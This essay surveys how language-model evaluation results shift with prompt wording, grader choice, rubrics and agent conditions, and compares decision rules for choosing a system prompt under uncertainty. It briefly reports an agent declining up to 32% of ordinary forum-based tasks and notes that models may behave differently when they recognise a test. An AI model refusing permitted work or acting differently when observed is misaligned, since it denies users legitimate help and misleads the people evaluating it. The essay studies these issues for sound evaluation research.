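Rankings improved less on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper's main result for this benchmark, a correlation of 0.90, also includes the three commercial models, for which the conventional method could not be used. If those models are clearly stronger under every template, including them raises the correlation even when the order of the other four still changes from one template to another.

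There are other remedies besides a language-model grader. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a program that recognises equivalent expressions already gave a rank correlation of 0.96. For multiple-choice questions, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores several paraphrases of each answer option. It paraphrases the wrong options too, because paraphrasing only the correct one raised scores by 5 to 9 points.

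#### Individual answers

Better scoring does not remove all of the sensitivity. Hua and colleagues had people mark a model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of questions overall, but for only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. As with model updates, gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out in the average.

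*The Wording Effect* (2026) counts these gains and losses separately, using rewordings that leave the correct answer unchanged. In one example, the answer is 188 mm under every wording, but when the question was restructured, Microsoft's Phi-4 replied that it did not have enough information.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) records how likely a system is to answer each question correctly across different wordings. Suppose a shop is choosing between two assistants. Assistant A answers 80% of questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none, while assistant B has an 85% chance of success on every question and wording. B has the higher average, but if the shop tries five wordings of each question, A gets 80% of the questions right every time and B only 44%. The shop might choose B to help more customers overall, or A if it wants customers with the same problem to get the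 same answer.

Wording matters less on tasks that a model has nearly mastered. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, tested nine open models on six datasets in 24 configurations, including paraphrases, typing errors and different amounts of randomness. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in how often a model gave the same answer in all 24 configurations. On film reviews, where accuracy was 95% to 97%, the models were fully consistent on 81% to 94% of cases, compared with the 33% to 54% expected if errors had occurred at random.

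However, high accuracy does not guarantee consistency. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, two OpenAI models differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. All the tasks involved classification, so the relation between accuracy and consistency may be weaker for free-form replies to customers.

#### Close rankings

When models have similar scores, even a small effect of wording can change their ranking. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typing errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU by only about 2%, but variation of this size was enough to reorder a leaderboard. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of 15 models for German public administration, found that changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by 0.034, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Some models still moved by as many as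 seven places, because a change of 0.01 or 0.02 is enough to move a model past several others in the middle of the ranking.

A company choosing a system prompt has the same difficulty. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 prompts on five random samples of questions, using three small open models and two benchmarks. With 200 mathematics questions per sample, the rankings for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had an average correlation of 0.91, yet three different prompts ranked first across the five samples. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, a different prompt ranked first in each sample.

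This does not contradict Hua and colleagues, because Du and colleagues varied which questions they asked and kept each prompt's wording fixed. Less rigid scoring could even make it harder to pick the best prompt, by removing false differences between prompts and leaving many near-ties. But choosing the wrong prompt from a near-tie causes little regret. If the best two prompts differ by half a point, choosing the second gives a regret of half a point.

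### Graders and rubrics

Checking an answer against a known solution is fairly easy for a language model. Hua and colleagues got almost the same results on ARC-Challenge when GPT-4o-mini replaced Gemini as the grader. Comparing two free-form replies is harder, and the verdict can change even if the grader's instructions stay the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models' replies to the same prompts. Repeating the grading without any changes moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. Anyone who tests a reworded grading prompt therefore needs to run the original twice to see how much the results change without rewording.

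Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took standard grading prompts, wrote four paraphrases of each, and had five language models grade with all of them. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.89 across repeated runs of an unchanged prompt, but across the paraphrases it averaged between 0.26 and 0.69, depending on the quality being graded. Ten people who graded with the same paraphrased instructions reached 0.80.

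They then used one grader to rank four models under the five prompts, with 100 examples per task. Kendall's τ, another measure of rank agreement, is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Grading task | Average τ | Rank positions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench quality, everyday dialogue | 1.00 | 0% |
| MT-Bench quality, persona dialogue | 0.80 | 10% |
| G-Eval quality, topical dialogue | 0.83 | 10% |
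| Summary quality, SummEval | 0.64 | 40% |
| Correctness, SQuAD v2 | 0.18 | 43.3% |

On SQuAD v2, a set of reading-comprehension questions, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and a Qwen model anywhere from first to last. This is surprising because graders had agreed more on correctness (0.47) than on MT-Bench's overall quality score (0.28). Agreement about single responses is a poor guide to whether a ranking will hold. A likely explanation is that the four models were nearly equal on SQuAD v2 and further apart on everyday dialogue, where the grader's inconsistencies could average out without changing the order. With only four models and 100 examples, the exact percentages are uncertain.

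Rewording also made little difference to how well the grades matched human ratings. On the three datasets with public ratings, the best prompt's correlation was at most 0.02 higher than the standard prompt's. Keeping only the scores that more than half of the five prompts agreed on raised the correlation, in one case from 0.54 for a plain average to 0.63. Part of this improvement may come from leaving out hard cases, since about 41% of the cases with more than two possible scores had no majority.

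Replacing the grader can have similar effects. In *ProactBench* (2026), pairs of graders agreed moderately on individual labels, with kappas of 0.35 to 0.46, but their rankings of models had correlations of 0.64 to 0.89. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that a Gemini grader and a Claude Sonnet grader ordered 18% to 29% of model pairs differently on Arena-Hard, although truncated answers may have affected these figures. A grader's reliability also depends on the task, so picking the most reliable one isn't a general solution. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among graders on one benchmark and 19th on another.

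#### Changes to the responses

Graders can also react to irrelevant features of the text they grade. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND tested four graders on four benchmarks, keeping the grading instructions fixed and altering the responses. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, the graders gave the expected score 35% to 53% of the time after changes to blank lines, spaces or indentation, and 60% of the time after paraphrasing. Formatting changes also affected grading more than paraphrasing did on a benchmark of harmful requests, but paraphrasing had the larger effect on one about national security.

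Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout cause more grading errors than changes in wording. The essay results support this only weakly. The graders scored only 37.5% on exact copies of the essays, so their ordinary inconsistency could explain most of the errors after layout changes. Each of these tests also used only about ten samples, so one essay could move a grader's result by ten points. None of the four graders was reliable on every benchmark.

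#### Changes to the rubric

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, gave GPT-4o-mini each scoring rubric in its original form, with the criteria in reverse order, and in different words, then compared its scores with human scores on four datasets. Results tended to shift more with methods that gave the grader the rubric directly than with the paper's own method, RULERS. RULERS turns the rubric into a fixed checklist, requires evidence from the text for each decision, and then adjusts the scores to match 200 human-graded examples. Its advantage was smaller where the rubric was short and simple.

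A fixed checklist makes scores steadier by holding the grader to one reading of the rubric, but if the rubric is vague, that reading may be wrong. A stable verdict can even mean that the grader is ignoring its instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 health conversations, which should have changed every verdict, but only 16.8% changed in the test with Gemma and 32.2% in the test with Llama. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but this is unlikely to explain so many unchanged verdicts. Before trusting a grader that gives the same result under every paraphrase, the shop should check that the grader's verdict changes when a correct answer is made wrong.

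### Conditions outside the model

An AI agent's score also depends on the software around the model and on the websites and tools the agent uses. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, propose that evaluators declare two things before reporting a score. The candidate boundary is what they are comparing, such as a bare model or a complete agent with its prompts and memory. The condition policy is whether they hold everything outside that boundary fixed or vary it deliberately.

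Whether a change tests robustness depends on whether the thing changed is part of what is being evaluated. If the shop is choosing a language model, it can try several system prompts to see whether the same model stays ahead. If it is choosing a complete assistant, the system prompt is part of the assistant, so changing it creates a new candidate. Customers' phrasing is not part of the model or the assistant, so varying it tests robustness in both cases.

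A web-browsing test can use the live web or a saved collection of pages. BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, has no fixed collection, so results depend on what the search service returns that day. BrowseComp-Plus supplies a fixed collection, which makes comparisons between models fairer. But as Zhu and colleagues point out, one fixed collection does not test robustness to a changing web. Evaluators would have to run the same agent on several dated collections, or on both the live web and a saved copy, to test this.

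*EverydayBench* (2026) graded the same agent runs on 77 online tasks soon after they finished, and again after 20 and 30 days. Scores fell because prices, review counts and availability had changed, so the live pages no longer supported some claims that had been correct. Comparisons between agents stayed largely stable, and fresh runs showed no systematic decline. An evaluator who graded one agent's runs immediately and another's a month later could mistake the effect of the delay for a difference in quality.

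The effect of a delay also varies by subject. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) repeated recorded calls to online tools, and only 33% of 938 completed calls gave identical results. The share was 90% for software-development tools but 19% to 25% for scholarly and government sources that rank search results. The benchmark scores agents against saved results because live scoring would favour or penalise them according to the subjects of their tasks.

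Model settings can affect results just as much. In *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026), Anthropic's command-line agent declined 32% of tasks based on a computer-building forum when it used the default model name "opus", but 7% to 11% when it used a specific model version. Direct requests to the same underlying model gave a similarly low rate. The paper attributes most of the gap to the agent's scaffolding and system prompt. But the agent software alone cannot explain the gap, because the same agent had the low rate when it used the specific version.

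When a benchmark has to change, Zhu and colleagues recommend running several systems on both the old and new versions. If all their scores shift by a similar amount and the ranking holds, the maintainers can present the two sets of results as a linked series. Otherwise, they should start a new series. Testing a single system would not be enough, because it can't show whether the change favours some systems over others.

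### Rewording alignment tests

Researchers know less about how wording affects alignment tests, which measure behaviour such as honesty or flattery. In 2026, a group of trainee researchers varied prompts from three such tests in 26 ways and gave the altered prompts to 14 models. They expected larger models to be less affected, and changes in tone or framing to matter more than changes in punctuation. The data were too noisy to support either expectation.

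Each test had only two or three original prompts, and the group ran each variation four times. On a yes-or-no measure, one different response out of four changes a prompt's rate by 25 percentage points. In the test for sycophancy, nearly all the models' responses varied more when the group changed the prompt than when it repeated the original, so wording probably had some effect there. The only variation with a consistent effect was presenting the situation as hypothetical, which increased sycophancy. But a hypothetical question may deserve a different answer. Rewording could also change a model's behaviour by affecting whether it recognises a test.

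### Systems that tie on one test

Even a perfectly repeatable test may not show which system to deploy. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that perform about equally well on unseen data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave differently in use, even if their training differed only in the random starting point, so choosing among them by test score is effectively arbitrary.

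Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped to predict the diagnosis in those data, so a model had to use it to get the best possible test score. With underspecification, a model that relies on the right features may score just as well as models that don't, but its score is no reason to pick it over them.

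The shop might have such a tie between two assistants. Assistant X answers 95% of routine questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, while assistant Y answers 90% and 80%. Both score 88% on the spring mix, but on the autumn mix X scores 77.5% and Y scores 85%. The average spring score doesn't show this difference, but the separate spring scores for routine and hard questions do.

D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test. A stratified test scores groups of cases separately and would reveal the difference between X and Y. A shifted test uses data that differ from the ordinary test data in a chosen way, such as noisier images. A contrastive test alters individual cases and checks whether the output changes when it should not. In vision, language and medical applications, they found that models that scored equally on ordinary tests got different results on stress tests.

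Later work measured how much this affects individual people. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) trained 1,500 medical models and found that equally valid ones gave some patients conflicting predictions. Larger, more accurate models disagreed less. Combining several models and withholding a prediction when they disagreed reduced conflicts and improved accuracy, though someone else then has to decide the withheld cases. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) extends the argument to financial forecasts, where outcomes are so noisy that very different models can have almost the same error. It treats a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient.

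### Building a plausible set

The experiments on wording, graders and settings suggest a way to build a plausible set of evaluation realisations:

1. Decide what belongs to the system under test. For the shop, this is the assistant with its system prompt and tools. The customers' wording, the grader and the date are outside it.
2. For each detail outside the system, list options that somebody might reasonably use. Sclar and colleagues included only formats that an ordinary, non-adversarial user might choose. The shop can take wordings from real messages.
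3. Check which options ask the same question and which ask a different one.
4. Run one realisation several times without changes to measure chance variation.
5. Run the others, and compare scores, rankings and decisions against limits set in advance.

*AlienBench* (2026) shows how to set such limits. It measures the originality of models' writing about alien planets, using a standard prompt and five rewordings. It counts results as stable across two wordings only if the model rankings correlate at 0.9 or higher and the models' average scores under the two wordings differ by at most 1 point on a 10-point scale. The second condition matters because a wording that lowered every score by 3 points would leave the ranking unchanged but could push every assistant below the shop's minimum.

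The set grows quickly, since five wordings, three graders, two scoring rules and four dates make 120 realisations. Changing one detail at a time would take only 11, but it would miss combinations, such as a grader that is unreliable only with one scoring rule. The shop can save money by merging realisations that consistently give the same results. It should keep those that give different results, because the set is meant to reveal those differences.

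#### When a paraphrase becomes a different question

A reworded task is still the same question if the correct answer stays the same in every case. A reworded grading prompt is equivalent to the original if a careful reader would give each response the same verdict under either wording. Small changes in wording can change the verdict. In one pair of prompts from Subasic and colleagues, the grader judges whether a reply is "understandable" under the first and "clear and easy to comprehend" under the second. A reply that makes sense only after rereading could pass under the first prompt and fail under the second.

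People rated how closely the paraphrases matched in the task they asked for, and the average was 76 out of 100, so some differences in meaning probably remained. But human graders agreed well when using these prompts, which suggests that such differences explain only part of the language models' disagreement.

Other changes are larger. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) compares a standard rubric, which asks for the better response, with a strict one, under which any material error is grounds for rejection. Suppose one reply explains a refund fully but gives a wrong phone number, and another is brief but has no errors. A grader may correctly prefer the first reply under the standard rubric and the second under the strict one.

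A different question can still belong in the plausible set if the evaluation description allows it. "Resolves customers' problems" could reasonably mean either that the reply helped overall or that it contained no serious errors. The shop should record these as separate interpretations. If two paraphrases give different results, the shop can look for a fault in the grader or collect more data. More data will not help when two interpretations give different results, so the shop has to decide what it wants or find an assistant that does acceptably well on both.

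Later dates are the hardest detail to include. In April, the shop can reweight its results to a half-and-half mix of questions and rescore old answers as if the return period were 14 days, but it cannot yet collect messages from customers who will learn over the summer which phrases get them a voucher.

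## Rules for choosing a behaviour when the evaluation is uncertain

A plausible set gives the online shop several scores for each behaviour it could deploy, and different scores may favour different behaviours. The shop therefore needs a rule for choosing. Robust selection rests on this argument:

1. When the shop chooses a behaviour, it does not know which evaluation realisation will match later use.
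2. The plausible set contains a realisation close to the one that will.
3. Therefore, a behaviour that scores well throughout the set will also score well in later use.

The first premise is only partly true, because the shop knows that December brings questions about late parcels, and it decides when to change its return period. The more it knows, the less reason it has to treat every realisation alike.

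The second premise is the hardest to defend, because nobody can check it before the later date arrives. The set need not list every possible future, because a behaviour that scores at least 75 on each realisation also averages at least 75 on any mixture of them, such as an autumn in which half the customers write as they did in spring. But if no realisation includes customers who have learned how to get an undeserved voucher, good scores across the set are no evidence about such customers.

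The conclusion also needs two assumptions that the premises leave out. The first is that similar realisations produce similar scores. If the difference between the future and the nearest realisation can change a behaviour's score by at most 5 points, a behaviour with a worst score of 75 will get at least 70. But a behaviour's score may change by more than that even between realisations that look similar, particularly if users react to the behaviour the shop has chosen. The second is that the measured scores are accurate, which is least likely to be true of the behaviour that ranks first.

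### One table and three choices

Suppose the shop has four candidate system prompts, A to D, and tests them under four realisations. "Spring" uses recorded spring questions and the usual grader. "Strict" uses the same questions and a stricter grader. "Reworded" uses other customers' wordings. "Autumn" simulates an equal mix of routine and hard questions with a 14-day return period.

| Prompt | Spring | Strict | Reworded | Autumn | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
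|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 84 | 90 | 58 | 82 | 58 | 17 |
| B | 80 | 78 | 79 | 75 | 78 | 75 | 16 |
| C | 88 | 82 | 80 | 66 | 79 | 66 | 10 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 56 |

Prompt A has the highest average score, B the highest worst-case score, and C the smallest maximum regret. D might be a prompt that answers every question with a link to the help page. Its score never changes, but every other prompt scores higher under every realisation. A company that chose the prompt with the least variation would therefore choose the worst one, so a stable score is not enough for robustness.

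#### Expected value

If the shop can give each realisation r a probability p(r), it can choose the behaviour b with the highest expected score:

max_b Σ_r p(r) s(b, r)

where s(b, r) is the score of behaviour b under realisation r. With equal probabilities, this is the plain average and the choice is A.

Choosing B instead of A protects against a lower score under Autumn, where B scores 17 points more, but gives up an average of 11 points under Spring, Strict and Reworded. If Autumn has probability p and the other three are equally likely, B has the higher expected score when 17p > 11(1 − p), or when p is above about 0.39.

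That threshold depends on how the remaining probability is divided. If all of it goes to Spring, where A is furthest ahead, B overtakes A only when Autumn's probability reaches 0.48. If all of it goes to Strict, B overtakes A at 0.26, and C is the best of the three between 0.20 and 0.31.

Equal weights also favour the conditions that the shop happens to test most. If it added three slight variations of Autumn with the same scores, the averages would become 71.7 for A, 76.7 for B and 73.4 for C. B would then come first, although the shop had learned nothing new about the autumn.

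#### Maximin

Maximin ignores probabilities and picks the behaviour with the best worst score:

max_b min_r s(b, r)

Maximin chooses the behaviour with the best worst score, which here is B. Adding copies of Autumn doesn't change the choice, but adding a single extreme realisation can. Suppose the shop adds a test in which organised fraudsters try every known trick, and the scores are 30 for A, 20 for B, 25 for C and 40 for D. D now has the best worst score, because it only sends a link and so cannot be tricked. The objection that robust selection is too cautious is therefore a serious one for maximin.

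Maximin is also sensitive to how harshly a grader marks. If the strict grader took another 30 points off every prompt's score, the worst scores would be 54 for A, 48 for B, 52 for C and 10 for D. The choice would switch from B to A, even though the deduction was the same for all four prompts.

The statistician Abraham Wald built a theory of decisions around the worst case. The maximin rule chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is best. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972, first published 1954) calls the version of this rule that uses raw scores "utterly untenable" for statistics. He gives the example of a person choosing between buying a new ladder and using an old one that may be defective. Buying the new ladder loses 1 unit. Using the old one gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Under maximin, the person buys the new ladder because the most they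 can lose is 1 unit instead of 10.

Now suppose a free test catches 99% of defective ladders and never fails a sound one. Someone who relied on the test would get −1.09 on average with a defective ladder (0.99 × −1 + 0.01 × −10), slightly worse than the −1 from always buying a new one. Under maximin, the person would therefore throw the ladder away whatever the test found. A shop that used maximin could ignore strong evidence about its customers in the same way.

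#### Minimax regret

Savage's alternative compares each behaviour with the best one available under the same realisation:

R(b, r) = max_b′ s(b′, r) − s(b, r)

The shop then picks the behaviour whose largest regret is smallest:

min_b max_r R(b, r)

C trails the best behaviour by 8 points under Spring (where A is best), 2 under Strict, 10 under Reworded, and 9 under Autumn (where B is best). Its largest regret is therefore 10, compared with 17 for A and 16 for B. Savage called regret "loss" because he thought "regret" sounded too emotional.

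Regret handles the earlier problem cases better. Taking 30 points off every prompt under Strict leaves every regret unchanged. After the fraud test, C still has the smallest maximum regret, at 15. With the ladder, relying on the test has a maximum regret of 0.09, compared with 2 for always buying a new one. But comparing regrets still requires a point to mean the same under every grader. If one grader spreads its scores twice as widely as another, the regrets under it are twice as large.

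Savage's rule also allows random choices. If the shop sent about 48% of its conversations to A and the rest to B, its average regret would be at most about 8.2, which is lower than C's 10. Running both prompts would also let the shop keep comparing them. But individual customers would be treated differently, which may be unacceptable when deciding who gets a refund.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that would not itself be chosen can change the choice. Suppose a fifth prompt, E, scores 50 under Spring, Strict and Reworded, and 95 under Autumn. E's maximum regret is 46, so the shop would not pick it. But E raises the best available score under Autumn from 75 to 95, which increases the maximum regret to 37 for A, 20 for B and 29 for C. The shop would now pick B instead of C. Savage credits this objection to Herman Chernoff and compares the effect to a customer switching to duck on hearing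 that the butcher also has goose. He answers that minimax regret is only a rule of thumb and that nobody claims it finds the best option.

#### Setting a minimum score

The shop could also set a minimum and, among the prompts that always reach it, choose the one with the best average. With a minimum of 55 it would choose A, with 65 it would choose C, and with 70 it would choose B. This rule comes closest to "acceptably well" in the definition of robust selection, and to use it the shop has to state what it considers acceptable.

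Setting a minimum for the worst case, rather than maximizing it, also limits the loss of peak performance. Under pure maximin, a company would give up any amount of ordinary performance for the smallest improvement in the worst case. Savage discusses an example in which a statistician estimates how often a coin lands heads. With a large sample, the estimate that does best in the worst case has an expected squared error 0.64% smaller than the ordinary estimate's for a fair coin. But the ordinary estimate is better once the coin's chance of heads is more than about four percentage points from one half. Similarly, a shop that would accept a worst-case score of 74 as readily as 75 should not give up much ordinary performance to gain the extra point.

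Mathematicians have studied the properties of such rules since at least Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951). The examples here suggest that a company should apply several of them. The choice of rule hardly matters if they all select the same behaviour, but if they don't, as with A, B and C, the company has to decide how much ordinary performance to give up for protection.

### Sets of probabilities and the amount of caution

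A shop may know too little to give Autumn a single probability but still be confident that the probability lies between 10% and 30%. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) provides a rule for such cases.

These rules start from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. When a correct guess pays $100, people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they choose. No single probability can explain this, because black and red in the second urn cannot both be less likely than one half. The preference makes sense for someone who thinks the share of either colour could be anywhere from 40% to 60% and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff. A bet on the second urn is then worth $40, compared with $50 for the first.

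The general rule is to choose the behaviour with the highest value of

V(b) = min_{p∈C} Σ_r p(r) s(b, r)

where C is the set of probability distributions that the decision-maker considers possible. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must choose as if by this formula. Most of the axioms are standard, such as having consistent preferences. Two matter most here:

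- Mixing two options with the same guaranteed outcome, in the same proportions, does not change which of them a person prefers.
- If two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either, because one may do well where the other does badly.

The theorem shows that some set C describes the preferences of anyone who satisfies the axioms, but it does not determine which set. Two such people can have very different sets, so the theorem does not answer the objection that the choice of set is arbitrary.

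If Autumn's probability is between 10% and 30%, with the rest shared equally, the lowest expected scores are 80.4 for A, 77.8 for B and 78.1 for C, so the shop chooses A. If the range is 10% to 50%, the lowest scores are 74.0, 77.0 and 74.7, so the shop chooses B. Only the upper end of the range affects these scores, because A, B and C all do worst under Autumn.

A has a higher expected score than B at every probability between 10% and 30%, but if the range extends to 50%, the order depends on the probability. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if it is at least as good under every distribution in the set, and "subjectively rational" if it is at least as good when each option is judged by its lowest expected value in that set. When reporting its decision, the shop can defend A to anyone who accepts the 10% to 30% range. With the wider range, its choice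 of B also depends on its attitude to uncertainty.

#### The size of the set

Distributionally robust optimisation uses the same idea as a method of calculation. As Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, set it out, the problem is

min_x max_{P∈𝒫} E_P[ℓ(x, Z)]

where x is the decision, Z is the uncertain quantity, ℓ is the loss and 𝒫 is a set of probability distributions. Minimising the largest expected loss is equivalent to maximising the smallest expected score. A common way to build 𝒫 is to start from one reference distribution and include everything within a chosen distance of it.

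That distance controls how cautious the rule is. *Scenario Reduction for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes the two extremes. If 𝒫 contains only one distribution, the rule is ordinary expected value, and if it contains every distribution over the listed outcomes, the rule is maximin.

In the shop example, suppose the reference distribution gives each of the four realisations a probability of 25%, and 𝒫 contains every distribution within a total variation distance ρ of it. For each of prompts A, B and C, the worst distribution in 𝒫 gives Autumn ρ more probability than the reference does, taken first from the realisation where that prompt does best.

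| Distance ρ | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 79.0 | A |
| 0.10 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 76.8 | A |
| 0.20 | 74.4 | 77.0 | 74.6 | B |
| 0.75 | 58.0 | 75.0 | 66.0 | B |

The choice changes at a distance of about 0.12. At 0.75 all the probability is on Autumn, so a larger distance would change nothing.

In addition to setting a distance, *On Data-Driven Robust Optimization With Multiple Uncertainty Subsets* (2025) divides the possible outcomes into groups and estimates each group's probability. Using more groups generally makes the choice less cautious. With a single group, changing the distance has no effect, because all the probability can already fall on that group's worst outcome.

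Kuhn and colleagues point out that a company can shrink the set as it collects data. If the reference distribution approaches the true one and the distance falls to zero, the method becomes ordinary expected value. This is reasonable when the uncertainty comes from a small sample, but it gives no protection against drift, however many spring conversations the shop collects. The shop needs a separate allowance for change, which it can't calculate from the sample size.

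In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) set an unacceptable level of performance and calculate the smallest change in the data that would produce it, rather than choosing in advance how far the data might shift. The change can alter individual cases, make some groups of cases more common, or both.

In the shop's table, about 18% of the probability would have to move to Autumn before the expected score of A or C fell below 75, while B's would never fall that low. The shop can then ask whether an 18-point change is likely, which is easier to discuss than an abstract distance. This partly answers the objection about arbitrary sets, but the shop still has to choose the 75 and decide which realisations to include, and Blanchet and colleagues have to set the relative cost of altering cases and reweighting them. Without Autumn in the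 table, A would be the best prompt under every realisation, and the calculation would not show the risk of choosing it.

### The optimiser's curse

So far we have treated the scores in the table as exact, but in practice each one contains some error, and the behaviour with the highest score is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

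The effect weakens as the true values get further apart, because the person then picks the best option more often. The original paper overstated how quickly it weakens. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that with true values 1 unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally published, even though the person picks the best option 73% of the time.

Suppose the shop tests ten prompts that are all equally good, with a true score of 70 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the winner's measured score averages

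70 + 1.54 × 5 = 77.7

The choice does no harm here, since all the prompts are equally good. But the shop will expect a score of 77.7 and get 70, and it may mistake the drop for drift.

Averaging over several realisations helps if their errors are independent. With four realisations, the standard deviation halves to 2.5 and the winner's average falls to 73.8. Errors may not be independent, though. A grader may like one prompt's friendly tone under every wording of the question, so that prompt benefits each time. If ϱ is the correlation between a prompt's errors in different realisations and k is the number of realisations, the standard deviation of the average is

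5 × √(ϱ + (1 − ϱ)/k)

With a correlation of 0.8 and four realisations, this is 4.6, and the winner still averages 77.1. Even with unlimited realisations, it would average 76.9. A large plausible set that always uses the same grader may therefore add little protection. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) make a similar point about measuring people in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Several indicators may agree because they share a bias, so their agreement is evidence only if there is a good explanation of why they measure the intended property.

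The same problem can affect the other rules. Taking the lowest of four noisy scores makes each prompt look worse than it is, while choosing the prompt with the highest low score makes the winner look better. With ten equal prompts and independent errors, the two effects happen to cancel out, and the winner's worst score averages about 70. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, it averages about 75, so the shop overestimates the winner's minimum by 5 points.

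Measured regret is also biased upward, because it compares each prompt with the highest scorer, whose score is usually inflated by luck. All ten equal prompts have a true regret of 0, but their measured regret averages 7.7 under each realisation. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) found this bias in a real search for prompts that detect toxic text in several languages. The best discarded prompt initially appeared to beat the chosen one by 0.021 in balanced accuracy for the worst-off group, but the difference was −0.001 after adjustment for picking the best of 5 to 17 noisy results.

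#### Measuring and reducing the error

Public rankings of language models have the same problem. In a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models shared first place with 79.2%. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

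Xu and colleagues' method repeatedly draws a smaller sample of tasks (268 at a time for SWE-bench Verified) and ranks the models again. It records how far each winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full set, then scales the average excess down to allow for the smaller sample. To check the method, they chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the first-place model's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

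The shop can use the same idea by choosing a prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeats this with different splits of the questions. In its experiments, accounting for how the prompt was selected could change whether a tuned prompt appeared better than the default.

Fresh questions don't remove an error that both sets of questions share. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a noise-free case in which a statistical model is used to pick the treatment level with the best predicted outcome. The model is accurate on past data but wrong about the level picked. That level's predicted outcome is comparable to the best achievable one, but its actual outcome is zero. Splitting the data does not reveal the error, because both halves contain the same kind of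 past cases. In the shop example, a grader that wrongly rewards long answers would also reward them on new questions.

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian. It starts with a prior distribution of how good the options are likely to be, and moves each estimate towards the prior's mean. Suppose prompts typically score around 70, with a standard deviation of 5. Prompt X scores 82 on a few conversations, with a standard error of 10, while prompt Y scores 80 on many, with a standard error of 2.5. The adjusted scores are 72.4 for X and 78 for Y, so the shop should choose Y. If both standard errors were the same, the adjustment would lower the scores without changing their order.

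Comparing even one new prompt with the current one can produce the effect, if the shop adopts the new prompt only when it measures better. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out a case in which the new prompt is really 5 points worse and the error in the comparison has a standard deviation of 5 points. The new prompt will measure better about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 7.6 points, so the shop sees an average improvement of 2.6 points even though it has adopted a worse prompt.

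### Whether future use has probabilities

Expected value, distance-based sets and Bayesian corrections all require probabilities. Mukundan and colleagues, who write about regulating AI that affects people's jobs, health care and legal rights, doubt that anyone can justify these probabilities for open-ended use of language models. Future conversations need not follow a distribution that an evaluator writes down over everything users might type. What users type depends on their choices, the model's earlier replies, the interface and the task, and past conversations alone do not determine how these will combine later. An average benchmark score does not guarantee later performance unless an evaluator can justify a link between the test data and future use.

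They make an exception for narrow, well-defined workflows. A form that accepts an order number and returns a delivery date, for example, may have traffic stable enough for a probability to be meaningful. For other uses, they recommend testing across plausible environments and making narrower claims. When the evidence supports only a range of values, they ask whether the proposed action is justified across the whole range.

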